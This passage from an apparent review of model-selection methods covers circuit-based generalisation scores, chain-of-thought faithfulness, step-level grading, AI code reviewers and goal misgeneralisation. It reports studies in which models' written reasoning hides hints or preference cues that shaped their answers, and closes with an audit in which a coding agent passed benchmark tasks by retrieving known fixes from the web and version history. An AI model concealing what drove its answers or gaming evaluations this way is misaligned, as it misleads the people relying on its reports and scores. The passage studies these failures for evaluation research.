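The gain is tiny on PACS but substantial on the camera-trap pictures, and the score beat in-distribution accuracy on 11 of the 12 tasks. On Camelyon17, a method that needs no circuits and estimates accuracy from the model's confidence did almost as well, at 0.82.

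Peng and colleagues report a headline average improvement of 13.4% over existing measures, which is the difference between 0.766 and 0.632 on *Inside-Out*'s composite score. That score combines three measures, including R², which measures how well a straight line fits the data. Most of the gain on PACS comes from R² (0.862 against 0.765). A better fit helps with predicting a model's accuracy, but choosing between models only requires ranking them correctly.

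The average results for each starting point suggest that the better correlations might not have led to much better choices:

| Starting point | PACS: familiar / new (%) | Camera traps: familiar / new (%) | Camelyon17: familiar / new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 47.7 / 20.1 | 56.5 / 22.1 | 93.4 / 68.6 |
| MAE | 58.0 / 24.2 | 63.3 / 22.0 | 91.2 / 83.6 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | 92.1 / 69.5 | 77.2 / 33.4 | 95.5 / 88.1 |
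| CLIP (LAION) | 91.3 / 69.3 | 75.0 / 33.8 | 96.2 / 88.7 |
| ImageNet-21k | 96.6 / 67.7 | 80.7 / 34.4 | 97.9 / 91.7 |
| ImageNet-1k | 92.2 / 65.8 | 77.1 / 28.6 | 96.4 / 90.8 |

On Camelyon17, models with random starting weights beat those from MAE at the familiar hospitals but did 15 points worse at new ones. This reversal is serious, and it lowers the correlation for in-distribution accuracy. But a developer choosing the highest in-distribution accuracy would have picked the ImageNet-21k models, which came first at both familiar and new hospitals. They also came first on the camera-trap pictures, both in and out of distribution. On PACS, choosing them over OpenAI's CLIP would have lowered accuracy by about two points. These are averages over many models, so individual choices could have turned out differently.

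The design of the score also relied partly on labelled out-of-distribution data. Peng and colleagues noticed the contrast between deep and shallow layers while analysing these same tasks, and they judged values of $\tau$ by how well the resulting score correlated with out-of-distribution performance. For a version of the score that counts only connections between deep layers, the rank correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on $\tau$. Another version worked best with a different value. A developer could copy the published settings, but they might not suit a new dataset.

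Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Circuit discovery took about 1.6 seconds for a batch of 32 pictures, compared with 0.12 seconds for an ordinary run, and an approximation cut the discovery time by a factor of about five.

### Comparing circuits across domains

If a model recognises cows by their shape, it should use much the same circuit for a photograph of a cow as for a painting of one, and a different circuit for camels. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) turns these two expectations into a Circuit Alignment Score (CAS).

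For each class, they extract one circuit from each of two domains. They then compare the circuits with a graph kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two networks of nodes and connections from 0 to 1. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in the first domain and the circuit for class $j$ in the second. With $c$ classes, the score is the average same-class similarity minus the average cross-class similarity:

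$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i} S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}.$$

Here are possible results for two models, with cows first and camels second:

$$S_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 0.5 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Model A scores 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, and model B scores 0.75 − 0.55 = 0.20. Each animal's circuit carries over between domains equally well in both models. B scores lower because its circuit for cows in photographs looks a lot like its circuit for camels in paintings, which suggests that B may confuse the two animals.

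Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 models, combining four architectures, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation (measures against overfitting). They calculated CAS using only the training domains and compared it with accuracy on a domain left out of training. Besides PACS, they used two larger collections, Office-Home and DomainNet.

| Rank correlation with OOD accuracy | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
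|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Validation accuracy on training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

They also checked how long a shortlist a developer would need. With cartoons as the unfamiliar domain, the best of the 48 models was among the top five by CAS and the top seven by validation accuracy. A method based on confidence needed the top 18. This tests selection more directly than a correlation like 0.88, which could be that high even if the best model ranked far down the list. But it covers one domain, and the CAS shortlist is only two models shorter than the one based on validation accuracy. A developer who can't test a shortlist needs to know how accurate the top-ranked model is, which the length of the shortlist doesn't show.

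Banerjee and colleagues prove that their rankings become more reliable as the number of domains grows. If two models' scores differ by $m$ on average, and that difference has variance $\sigma^2$ across domains, the chance of putting the two in the wrong order with $M$ domains is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}.$$

Suppose the average difference is 0.10 and its standard deviation is 0.15. With three domains, as on PACS, the bound is 0.75, which guarantees almost nothing. Bringing it down to 0.05 would take 45 domains. (The true chance of an error is probably much lower, since this kind of bound is loose.)

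The proof is about how the models rank on CAS, not on accuracy. To connect the two, Banerjee and colleagues assume that whenever one model is more accurate than another across domains, it also has a higher average CAS. They prove a related result only for models with perfect accuracy, and otherwise support the assumption with the observed correlations. A correlation of 0.88 falls short of the perfect agreement the assumption requires, although having so few domains could explain some of the gap.

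The assumption can fail when every training domain contains the same shortcut. If cows stand on grass and camels on sand in all of them, a model that classifies by background will use one stable circuit for green and another for sand. It will get a high CAS but misclassify a cow on a beach. The score can expose a shortcut only if the model's circuits change between training domains.

A low CAS can also be misleading. Banerjee and colleagues see the score's ability to detect rerouted computation as an advantage, but the copying experiments in an earlier section found circuits that did the same job while sharing few edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that measuring the overlap between two circuits cannot replace checking whether they reproduce the model's behaviour.

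With only one training domain, there is nothing to compare across domains, and the correlation with accuracy fell to between about 0.39 and 0.52. A developer whose X-rays all come from one hospital would therefore get little from CAS.

### An unusual pool of candidates

The 48 models ranged from simple networks to vision transformers, so their accuracies differed widely, which makes high correlations easier to get. That isn't the whole explanation, because validation accuracy had the same advantage and did worse than CAS. CAS also worked within a single architecture, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.95, and within a single training method, with 0.89 to 0.96.

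Even in these narrower comparisons, the models differed in something the developer had chosen, such as the training method. In the bracket experiments, training settings alone could predict a network's rule better than its internals could. A similar baseline here would show how much the circuits add. Banerjee and colleagues also fixed the random seeds, so their results don't cover choosing between near-identical copies like D'Amour's 50, which is where developers most need help.

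Models with ordinary training had low CAS and low accuracy, while those trained with invariant risk minimisation, the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, had high CAS and high accuracy. This is odd because careful ordinary training did at least as well in DomainBed. Banerjee and colleagues cite DomainBed's own repository in a footnote as the source of the true accuracies, which makes the disagreement harder to explain.

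The ordinary models in this pool may have been poorly tuned. If so, CAS might have done well partly by picking up differences between training methods that wouldn't matter in a better pool. Someone should repeat the experiment with well-tuned ordinary models before developers rely on the result. Banerjee and colleagues recommend using CAS alongside conventional validation.

They also compared CAS with Dependency Depth Bias on vision transformers. Their correlations were close on PACS (0.91 and 0.89), but CAS had the higher one on DomainNet (0.74 against 0.63). According to Banerjee and colleagues, Dependency Depth Bias needs unlabelled pictures from the new domain, so CAS may suit developers who don't yet know where people will use their model.

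### How a score can track generalisation and still choose badly

Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, did measure how well the chosen models performed after deployment. They tested scores that describe a network's internal state but not its mechanism. One kind was curvature, or how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change. The other was an activation score,

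$$P = \max_{B}\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\lVert A_{\ell,B} \rVert^2}{|B|\,w_\ell},$$

where $A_{\ell,B}$ contains the activations of layer $\ell$ on a batch $B$ of training examples, $w_\ell$ is the number of units in that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers. This is roughly the average squared activation, and lower values are supposed to be better.

The biology tasks were to predict the properties of molecules, the effects of mutations on proteins, and the response of cells to new drugs. In each replication, Nagarsekar and colleagues trained 48 networks with different settings and used each score to choose from the same 48. They expected the internal scores to help most where validation was least reliable.

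On the molecular tasks, rank transfer was decent (0.44 to 0.77), and choosing by activation score worked about as well as choosing by validation loss. On a protein task called Hydrophobic Core, rank transfer was −0.10, and there was plenty of room to improve: the networks chosen by validation loss had an average squared error of 22.92, while the best network in each pool averaged 20.58. Combining the activation score with validation loss raised the error by 0.73. Choosing by parameter count alone worked better than choosing by validation loss.

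On the molecular tasks, the activation score did correlate with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss in deployment and its loss in training. But the gap is only part of what a user experiences:

| | Training loss | Gap | Deployment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A perfect measure of the gap would select network A, even though B does better in deployment.

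A further problem with Hydrophobic Core was that the kind of network that worked best changed in deployment. Every protein variant in deployment was fitter than the fittest one in training, so the networks had to extrapolate. The best networks were four times as wide as those that validation selected, and were trained with about twice the learning rate. Among networks of the same architecture, those with sharper curvature did better, contrary to the usual expectation.

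The activation score's one apparent success was on Amylase, another protein task, where it beat validation loss in all 20 replications and reduced the error by 1.39. Without the researchers' further work, this would have been impressive evidence for choosing models by their internals.

But the networks chosen by this score had collapsed. In a typical one, 99.8% of the units were dead, meaning they output zero whatever the input. Dead units have no activation, so these networks got excellent scores. They predicted nearly the same value for every protein, and their error matched that of always guessing the training average. In 18 of the 20 replications, none of the working networks had a lower error than that guess.

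In 14 of the 20 replications, the predictions varied so little that the researchers couldn't calculate a rank correlation. A biologist couldn't use a collapsed network like this to choose which variants to make in the laboratory, because it can't rank them. When the researchers excluded collapsed networks, the advantage on Amylase was no longer statistically significant, but the harm on Hydrophobic Core remained.

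Scores based on mechanisms need the same check. CAS has some protection, because a network that treats every class alike should have similar circuits for all of them and so score near zero. Dependency Depth Bias has less protection, because if removing any one connection hardly changes the output, the score is a ratio of two numbers close to zero and could take almost any value.

### Language models

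No one seems to have made the direct comparison for language models, though there is some evidence that their circuits are related to how well they generalise. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun defined a model as stable if it applies a consistent circuit across different inputs, and found in three case studies that stability could predict aspects of generalisation.

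*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that models generalised better between formats of arithmetic problems when the problems engaged the same internal units. But entropy at the point where the model commits to an answer explained as much of the variation in correctness as the circuits did, and clearly more in the lower-resource formats. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible answers and low when it strongly favours one. It is a simpler measure that requires no correct answers or circuit discovery.

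The paper defends circuits on the grounds that entropy shows only that a model is uncertain, while circuits connect the uncertainty to the model's structure. That is a good reason for a researcher to study circuits, but a developer who just needs to pick a model doesn't need that connection and so has reason to try entropy first.

*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* argues that reverse-engineering circuits often fails to predict failures in deployment, and proposes measuring the whole system instead, much as doctors use biomarkers. The Amylase result is a reason for caution about this approach too, because a marker can be related to generalisation and still select a useless model.

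Audits that compare circuit findings with matched baselines are also rare, though they are getting easier to run. Seth and colleagues include such baselines in their toolkit, along with modules that use a circuit to prune or edit a model. The modules show whether a circuit is useful for changing one model, but not whether it helps to choose between several. None of the experiments in this section compared prompts or agents' policies.

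### What a direct test would need

Nagarsekar and colleagues' design would work well for testing circuit scores. Every selection method should choose from the same pool of models, which should include candidates with almost equal validation accuracy. Researchers should report the deployed accuracy of each method's choice alongside that of a random choice and of the best model in the pool. They should also include baselines that are easy to compute, such as confidence, training settings and the number of parameters.

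Such a test would need many domains. Zaveri's comparison of two selection rules had a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way, even with 14 new domains. If circuit scores varied as much between domains, narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 38 domains, and PACS has four. Researchers using the usual benchmarks could therefore easily miss a real benefit of one or two points, or mistake a lucky result for one.

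Until someone runs this test, a developer who can collect data from where the model will be used should probably put their effort into labeling it. Kay and colleagues' method often needed only a couple of dozen labels, and no circuit score has a comparable record. A developer who has several training domains but can't collect such data has a better reason to try CAS, perhaps to choose among candidates that validation accuracy can't separate. Even that use carries some risk, since on Hydrophobic Core validation loss alone did better than validation loss combined with the activation score.

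## Should a correct answer count when the written reasoning is wrong?

A correct answer can still count when the written reasoning is wrong, if people need only the answer. It falls short if they also asked for the reasoning, as they do with a proof, a lesson or a code review. Someone choosing between language models also needs to know whether bad written reasoning is a sign of a bad internal mechanism for producing the answer. Sometimes it is, but either the reasoning or the mechanism can be sound when the other isn't.

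### The text and the computation

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 6, and a note in the prompt gives the answer as 102, which happens to be right. Here are four ways the model could arrive at 102:

| Written reasoning | Mechanism | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | The model writes 60 + 42 = 102 and gets its answer from those steps |
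| Sound | Unsound | It copies 102 from the note, then writes the same steps |
| Unsound | Sound | It writes 60 + 48 = 102, but a separate internal calculation, which works for other numbers too, produces the answer |
| Unsound | Unsound | It copies 102 from the note and writes 60 + 48 = 102 |

A tester who checks the written steps will accept the first two models and reject the last two. But the models that will fail users are the ones that copy from the note. To find them, the tester has to change the note to 104 and see whether the answer changes too.

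Written reasoning can therefore go wrong in two ways. It is invalid if a step is wrong, and unfaithful if it misreports or leaves out what produced the answer. If the model copies the note and then writes correct steps, its written reasoning is valid but unfaithful. Claude's account of carrying the 1 was also valid but unfaithful, because it described a good method that Claude hadn't used.

The written reasoning can also help produce the answer, because a language model generates one word at a time and each word depends on those before it. To find out whether a model uses its written steps, researchers cut them short and see whether the answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) applied this test to models trained with rewards for correct answers. On some tasks, the answers stayed essentially the same. The models could solve many of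 the tasks without writing any reasoning, so training could raise their accuracy without shaping what they wrote.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A wrong step in an easy problem is therefore probably weak evidence about how the model reached its answer. It is stronger evidence when the model can't solve the problem without writing out its reasoning.

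### Hints that go unmentioned

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits Turpin and colleagues (2023) with the usual test of faithfulness. They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

*CRoS* (2026) describes a careful way to score such a test. The researchers keep only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint, then add a hint that points to a wrong answer. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, they calculate the share in which its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence. If a model switches on 60 questions and acknowledges the hint on 15 of them, it scores 25%. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to produce the hinted answer by chance.

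In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so greater length did not indicate that the reasoning was faithful.

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, so a ten-point difference between two models scored by different methods is weak evidence that the models differ.

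These tests mostly use wrong hints, which lead to wrong answers. A correct hint is closer to the case of a right answer reached by the wrong route. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Agents also pick up cues from emails and documents that they retrieve with tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models evidence of a person's political, ethical or other preferences, then a task where the models could tailor their answers to those preferences. The researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, a stricter test than whether it mentioned the preference. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the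 same words came from the user. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points.

A model that rarely records such decisions may still be the better choice if it rarely follows the cues. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculate

$$\text{unrecorded adoption} = \text{share of cues followed} \times (1 - \text{share of those recorded}).$$

Suppose one model follows 80% of cues and records half of those decisions in its written reasoning, while another follows 20% and records a tenth. The first follows a cue without recording it in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for the second, even though the second looks much less faithful because it records a smaller share of its decisions.

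They also asked another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect tailored answers. It had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.73 when it could read both the answer and the reasoning. Access to the reasoning accounted for at most 0.019 of that AUC, and it made no detectable difference for cues that came from tools.

Is faithful reasoning at least a sign of accuracy? Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, tested this with a measure based on how much each step depends on earlier ones. Suppose step 5 follows logically from steps 2 and 3 alone. If steps 1 and 4 also affect how likely the model is to write step 5, the text is hiding some of what the model relies on. Let $D_2$ be the dependence that the logic accounts for and $D_1$ the rest:

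$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}.$$

On mathematical and multi-step questions, unfaithfulness was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, though it was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer. A developer who wants to give an auditor faithful reasoning has a good reason to select for it, but shouldn't expect this to make the model more accurate.

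### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

Hint tests measure faithfulness. Step-level scoring checks validity, and researchers began comparing it with answer-level scoring at about the same time.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on grade-school word problems. People checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. The best earlier system had at least one faulty step in 14.0% of such solutions, compared with 3.4% for their best model. The last column below combines their two error rates.

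| Training | Correct answer (%) | Of these, with a faulty step (%) | Answer and steps correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for correct final answers | 83.4 | 12.4 | 73 |
| Imitation of human solutions | 85.2 | 4.4 | 81 |
| Imitation, then rewards from a learned scorer | 87.3 | 3.4 | 84 |

The order of the models stays the same, but the gap between the first two grows from under two points to about eight. The step figures are rough. The first model's 12.4% becomes 2.1% if both raters must agree on a fault, and 22.8% if one rater is enough.

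The learned scorer in the last row was trained only on whether final answers were correct, yet its judgements matched people's labels for the steps better than they matched the final-answer labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to their dataset, but it suggests that training on answers can sometimes teach a model to check steps.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used step-level scoring to choose between solutions. They trained one scorer on 800,000 human labels for individual steps and another on whether final answers were correct. Each scorer then picked the best of 100 solutions to each question. The questions came from exams too recent for the model that wrote the solutions to have seen in training. The step-trained scorer's choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained scorer. The most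 common answer was correct 61.3% of the time.

This is some of the best evidence that selecting by process helps on unfamiliar questions. But the scorer was used to choose between solutions from one model, and it scored their text, not the model's internals. The two scorers were also trained on different solutions. In a smaller experiment where both were trained on the same solutions, the scorer trained with step labels still did better.

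Whether a solution is rejected also depends on how the developer combines its step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. Multiplying also penalises long solutions, because 50 steps at 99% each give only about 61%. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) instead averages the scores and calls a solution flawed if the average is below 0.8. A five-step solution with four perfect steps and one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8, so it passes.

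### Does requiring sound reasoning change the ranking?

A correct answer can count even when the written reasoning is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reconsidered a puzzling result about models trained on rewards for correct answers. Such a model beats its base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model catches up and sometimes overtakes it when each gets many attempts and needs only one correct answer.

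The usual measure is Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts has the correct answer. If a model makes $G$ attempts and $C$ of them are correct, then

$$\text{Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-C}{K} \Big/ \binom{G}{K}.$$

CoT-Pass@K replaces $C$ with $D$, the number of attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct. Here is an invented case with ten attempts at one problem and $K = 3$:

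| | Correct answers | With correct reasoning | Pass@3 | CoT-Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Trained model | 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The base model ranks first on answers, and the trained model ranks first once the reasoning has to be right as well.

Wen and colleagues found this kind of reversal on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition. With enough attempts, the base model matched or passed the trained one on answers alone, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was less clear on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

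A small AI model judged the reasoning, because there were too many solutions for people to read. The judge was itself a reasoning model, so it may have favoured the trained model's thorough style over the base model's rougher working. Wen and colleagues ran the judge several times on each solution and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. The trained model still scored highly even when every run had to approve the reasoning.

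They also argue that rewarding correct answers encourages correct reasoning, as long as correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. But this holds only on average. A faulty solution that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as a sound one. Late in their training run, nearly all the answers to the easier questions were correct, but many of the solutions still had flawed reasoning.

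Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had 13 people with olympiad-level experience grade more than 5,000 proofs by AI models. Requiring a correct proof cost Gemini 2.5 Pro 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 almost 30%. With losses like these, o3 would need about 1.3 times as many correct answers as Gemini to stay level. If Gemini answered more than about 76% of the problems correctly, o3 would fall behind even with a perfect score on answers. (Both are 2025 models, and much stronger ones have replaced them.)

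The drop can be larger still when a problem is easy to guess. One problem in the training data of Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, amounts to finding the smallest value of

$$f(a,b)+f(b,c)+f(c,a), \qquad \text{where } f(x,y)=\sqrt{x^2+(1-y)^2}.$$

Setting $a$, $b$ and $c$ to ½ gives $3\sqrt2/2$, which is the right answer, but it doesn't show that no other values give a smaller result. When Sheng and colleagues gave credit only for sound steps, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 points, and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. The four AI judges that checked the steps may have caused part of that drop, because each solution had to satisfy all four, and the judge that checked calculations agreed with people only 71% of the time.

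AI judges can be too lenient as well. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes one that solved the problem itself, confirmed the final answer and missed that the steps were scrambled. Another noticed that the steps ran backwards, but made up a justification and gave full marks. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, two automatic checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps in correct answers, and how often they flagged a model's steps did not predict the model's rank. A developer should have people grade a sample from each candidate before ranking them on AI-judged reasoning.

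The problem may be fairly small on some tests. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports very low reasoning scores for 66 of 996 correct answers to math problems, or 6.6%. If that share were similar for every candidate model, rejecting those answers would hardly change the ranking.

### AI reviewers of chip designs

In code review, a warning is more useful if it identifies the real fault. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models as reviewers of Verilog, a language engineers use to describe the circuits in a chip. In each of the benchmark's 114 pairs of modules, both modules are meant to meet the same specification, but one has a bug. The model sees one module at a time and labels it correct or buggy.

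The reviewers correctly flagged buggy modules 1,309 times. Two AI judges from different companies compared each explanation with the actual bug, a third settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation they marked as false. About 94% of the explanations cited the real defect. The judges marked 50 as citing a defect that didn't exist, and the person confirmed 48 of them. Most of the others that didn't cite the real defect were vague. In one case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a module with the wrong kind of reset, but they objected to legal code and never mentioned the reset.

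| Reviewer | Bugs flagged (%) | Flagged for the right reason (%) | Correct modules rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 97.4 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1 | 99.1 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 90.4 | 58.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7 | 41.2 | 41.2 |

Requiring the right reason moves Gemini 3.1 Pro into first place, but by only two modules, and Gemini 3.8 Flash regained one of those in the human check. GPT-4.1 falls further, from ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5 to six points behind it.

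A reviewer that called everything buggy would catch every bug, and Mahmud concludes that weaker reviewers were often right only because they rejected nearly everything. GPT-4.1's verdicts fit that conclusion, since it rejected 59% of the correct modules. But its explanations named the real defect in 103 of its 112 detections, and a developer who read only those would have thought it a good reviewer. Its verdicts on the matched correct modules showed its main weakness, rejecting correct code, much more clearly, and checking them required no judgement about its reasoning.

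### Prompts that win for the wrong reason

The default prompt in Mahmud's experiment asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. In 15 responses the two contradicted each other. Gemma 4 labelled one module correct, then worked through the logic and concluded that it was buggy.

Mahmud tried putting the reason first, and separately tried telling the reviewer to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. Averaged over the three models that benefited most, accuracy was:

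| | No instruction to trace | Instruction to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| Reason first | 81.4% | 86.7% |

Tracing helped only when it came before the verdict. The reason-first prompt also resolved all 15 contradictions correctly.

That looks like a clear win for the reason-first prompt, but it depends on the mix of examples. With GPT-4.1 mini, the new prompt cut false rejections from 53.5% to 18.4% and raised missed bugs from 2.6% to 14.0%. Half of Mahmud's modules were buggy. From these error rates, we can calculate the accuracy on a development set (the examples a developer uses to compare prompts) where nine in ten are buggy:

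| GPT-4.1 mini | Half buggy | Nine in ten buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 71.9% | 92.3% |
| Reason first | 83.8% | 85.5% |

On the second set, the verdict-first prompt would score higher because it makes the model more likely to answer "buggy", which is usually the correct answer there. A developer can catch this by reporting the two kinds of error separately.

Earlier work suggested that a prompt can succeed for reasons unrelated to its instructions. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2022) found that models learned sentence inference about as quickly with many irrelevant or misleading instructions as with good ones. A high score therefore didn't show that a model was following the prompt's wording.

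The position of the answer can also decide which prompt wins. When Mahmud showed reviewers both modules in a pair and asked which was correct, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs after the modules swapped places. In 16 of those, it chose whichever module came first. A developer who always listed the correct module first would have counted all 16 answers as correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in both orders on 98% of pairs.

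Suppose a developer is comparing two prompts on multiple-choice questions with four options, and the first option is correct in half of the development set. With prompt P, the model knows 60% of the answers and picks the first option for the rest. With prompt Q, it knows 66% and guesses at random. P scores 80% and Q scores 74.5%. After the developer shuffles the options so that each position is correct equally often, P falls to 70% and Q stays at 74.5%. (Options such as "both A and B" need rewriting before a shuffle.)

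Developers can treat wording and format the same way. They can paraphrase the questions, rename the labels from A–D to 1–4, or change the order of the worked examples, then compare the prompts on their average and worst scores across all versions. People should check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning, since changing a question's meaning may also change its correct answer.

Giving the same answer every time isn't enough, though. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models judge their own outputs. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to answer it. On clinical cases, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers accounted for benchmark scores. Self-consistency may therefore be a poor way to choose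 between two equally accurate models. Mahmud's reviewers were also consistent. When three of them judged each module five times, they gave the same verdict all five times on 93% to 94% of modules, and taking the majority verdict didn't improve accuracy.

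## Can the way a policy succeeds disqualify it?

The way a policy succeeds can disqualify it, even if every test run reaches the correct end state. Unlike a classifier, which gives one output for each input, a policy takes a series of actions, and many different series can lead to the same end state. A policy can reach that state by pursuing a goal that only happens to coincide with the intended one, exploiting the scoring, or skipping a required step. Its actions also have effects besides the end state. An assistant that finds the dates of a trip by reading a colleague's private email may book the right flight, but it still shouldn't have read the email.

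### Running past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents became good at these levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

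This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its skills would have died or got stuck. Langosco and colleagues think a wrong goal might be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent can do more damage than an incompetent one.

The number of coins collected can overstate how well an agent pursues the coin, because the coin often lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. A developer testing a candidate should also compare it with a policy that ignores the goal, to see how much success is possible without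 pursuing it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agents had learned. "Move right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. Agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they passed through and kept going right.

Examining the agents' internals would have led to a different answer. Each agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimate was highest just left of the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on it. A researcher who examined only the critic would have correctly concluded that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

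In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, even when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. Testing for the fault takes just as little effort, if someone thinks to move the coin.

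### Copying the fix

The CoinRun agents scored badly once the coin moved, but a policy that exploits flaws in its scoring can keep getting high scores, so a developer has to look at how it got them.

SWE-Bench Pro is a set of 731 programming tasks from public software projects. An agent changes the project's code, and hidden tests check the result. The projects' programmers have already solved these tasks, so the solutions are often available on the web or in the project's version history.

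*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max without seeing which had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working one out. It found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the project's history in 9%.

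Cursor then removed the history and restricted internet access. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor competes with other companies' coding tools, but bias is less of a concern here because it reported a larger drop for its own model.

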